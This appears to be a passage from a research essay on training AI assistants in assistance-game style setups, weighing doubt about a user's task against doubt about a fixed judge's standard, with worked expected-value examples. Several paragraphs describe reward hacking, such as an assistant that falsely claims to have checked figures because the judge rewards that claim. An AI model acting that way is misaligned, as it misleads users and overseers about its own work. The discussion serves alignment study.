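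| What the assistant could doubt | Example | Does it vary between training conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Which task this user has | Which Alex should get the report | Yes |
| Whether the task serves the user | Whether this Alex should get it, since he is about to join a competitor | No, the hidden description always counts as right |
| Whether the judge's standard is right | Whether a report deserves full marks for claiming that its figures are checked | No, the same judge scores every conversation |

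Training adjusts the assistant to maximise

E[ J(conversation, θ) ]

where J is the judge's score and the average runs over tasks drawn from the collection. Since θ changes from one conversation to the next, the assistant gains by finding it out. J stays the same, so the assistant can learn through trial and error what the judge rewards, and no reply from a user will change it.

The recipe therefore rewards the assistant for acting on doubt about which task the user has, but doesn't guarantee that it keeps track of that doubt. The agent that kept asking vague questions earned its reward without tracking its doubt, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about as often on easy grids as on hard ones. AssistanceZero does produce explicit probabilities for θ, which researchers can check against the real blueprint. Neither of the two closest language-model projects trains the assistant to produce such probabilities.

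Training can even discourage doubt about whether the task serves the user. Suppose the assistant knows that the user means the second Alex, who is leaving for a competitor. For 90% of such users, sending him the report is worth 10 points. The other 10% have forgotten that he is leaving, and for them sending it is worth −20. A reminder takes 1 point of effort and lets the users who forgot cancel, which is worth 0.

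- For real users, sending without a reminder is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and reminding them first is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.
- In training, the description says to send the report and the judge agrees, so sending without a reminder is worth 10 and reminding the user is worth 9.

The reminder would help real users, but training makes it less likely. The coding tasks in *SWEET-RL* have the same problem. If the finished code handles an unusual input badly and the tests expect that behaviour, an assistant that handles the input properly will fail them.

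Training an assistant to doubt the judge is even harder, because the judge's score is the only measure of success. Zhou and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge was easily distracted by a message's length and format and overlooked whether it helped with the task. Suh and colleagues tested an assistant with different judges from the ones used in training. This helps researchers notice such biases, but it gives the assistant no reason to question the score.

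### Does the theory leave more open?

A defender of the recipe can argue that it seems unfair to fault a trained model for treating J as settled, because the theory also fixes a standard. Both players know the reward function R and the prior, and only θ is hidden from the assistant, so even an ideal assistant has no doubts about R.

This reply is largely right, so the real difference is how much the prior leaves open. The theory doesn't require θ to be a task description that is always correct. Developers could include tasks that the simulated user would abandon if reminded of some fact, and have the judge reward the reminder. They could also use several judges with different standards and let the conversation contain evidence about which standard applies.

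Suppose an action is worth 10 under one standard, which applies in 80% of conversations, and −30 under another, which applies in the other 20%. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If finding out which standard applies reduces the value by 1, an assistant that does so and acts only under the first standard can expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Training would then reward the assistant for finding out which standard applies.

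Somebody still has to choose the standards and how often each applies. If every judge gives full marks to an assistant that falsely claims to have checked the figures, varying the judges won't teach it to check them. This is the earlier problem of a prior that leaves out the right answer. The goals in the system by Ma and colleagues can grow and change, but the reward is still the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to increase the user's influence over what happens next, which avoids guessing the user's intent. This standard is also fixed, and it could be wrong for a user who just wants the job done.

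The theory defines R as what the human wants, so R can't be mistaken, and an assistant that maximises it is helping the human. The reply overlooks that a judge's score, J, is only an attempt to measure what the human wants. An assistant that maximises J therefore helps only as far as the judge is right.

### A fixed reward can still produce questions

A system trained to maximise a fixed score can still check what the human wants, though Russell's criticism of fixed objectives can seem to imply otherwise. The rule for scoring AssistanceZero never changes, yet the assistant watches the human and learns from corrections, because its score depends on a blueprint it can't see. By the same reasoning, a fixed training reward is compatible with asking questions, provided that the user's goal θ varies between conversations, the user can reveal it, and the reward depends on getting it right.

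But this means that asking is poor evidence that a model has escaped the criticism. A model could ask which Alex the user means, and ask only when it is unsure, while still defining a good result as whatever its judge rewarded. Its questions would then help it earn a higher score from the judge. If the judge gives full marks when the model falsely claims to have checked figures, the model will send the right Alex a report with unchecked figures.

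Training doesn't necessarily produce this pattern. Before any of these rewards apply, language models learn from a great deal of human writing, including writing about bad instructions and flawed tests, and some of what they learn may remain after later training. A model might warn the user about the competitor even though no judge rewarded it for doing so. To find out, researchers would need tests in which the request is clear but the model has evidence that it is a mistake, or that the usual measure of success is misleading. The benchmarks for clarifying questions mostly test whether a model can recover a hidden intent, and they score it against an answer the researchers treat as correct.

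The distinction matters most once the assistant knows which task the user has. It then faces a small version of the problem of fully updated deference. It would wait for approval only if a rule required it or if it doubted that the task or the standard was right.
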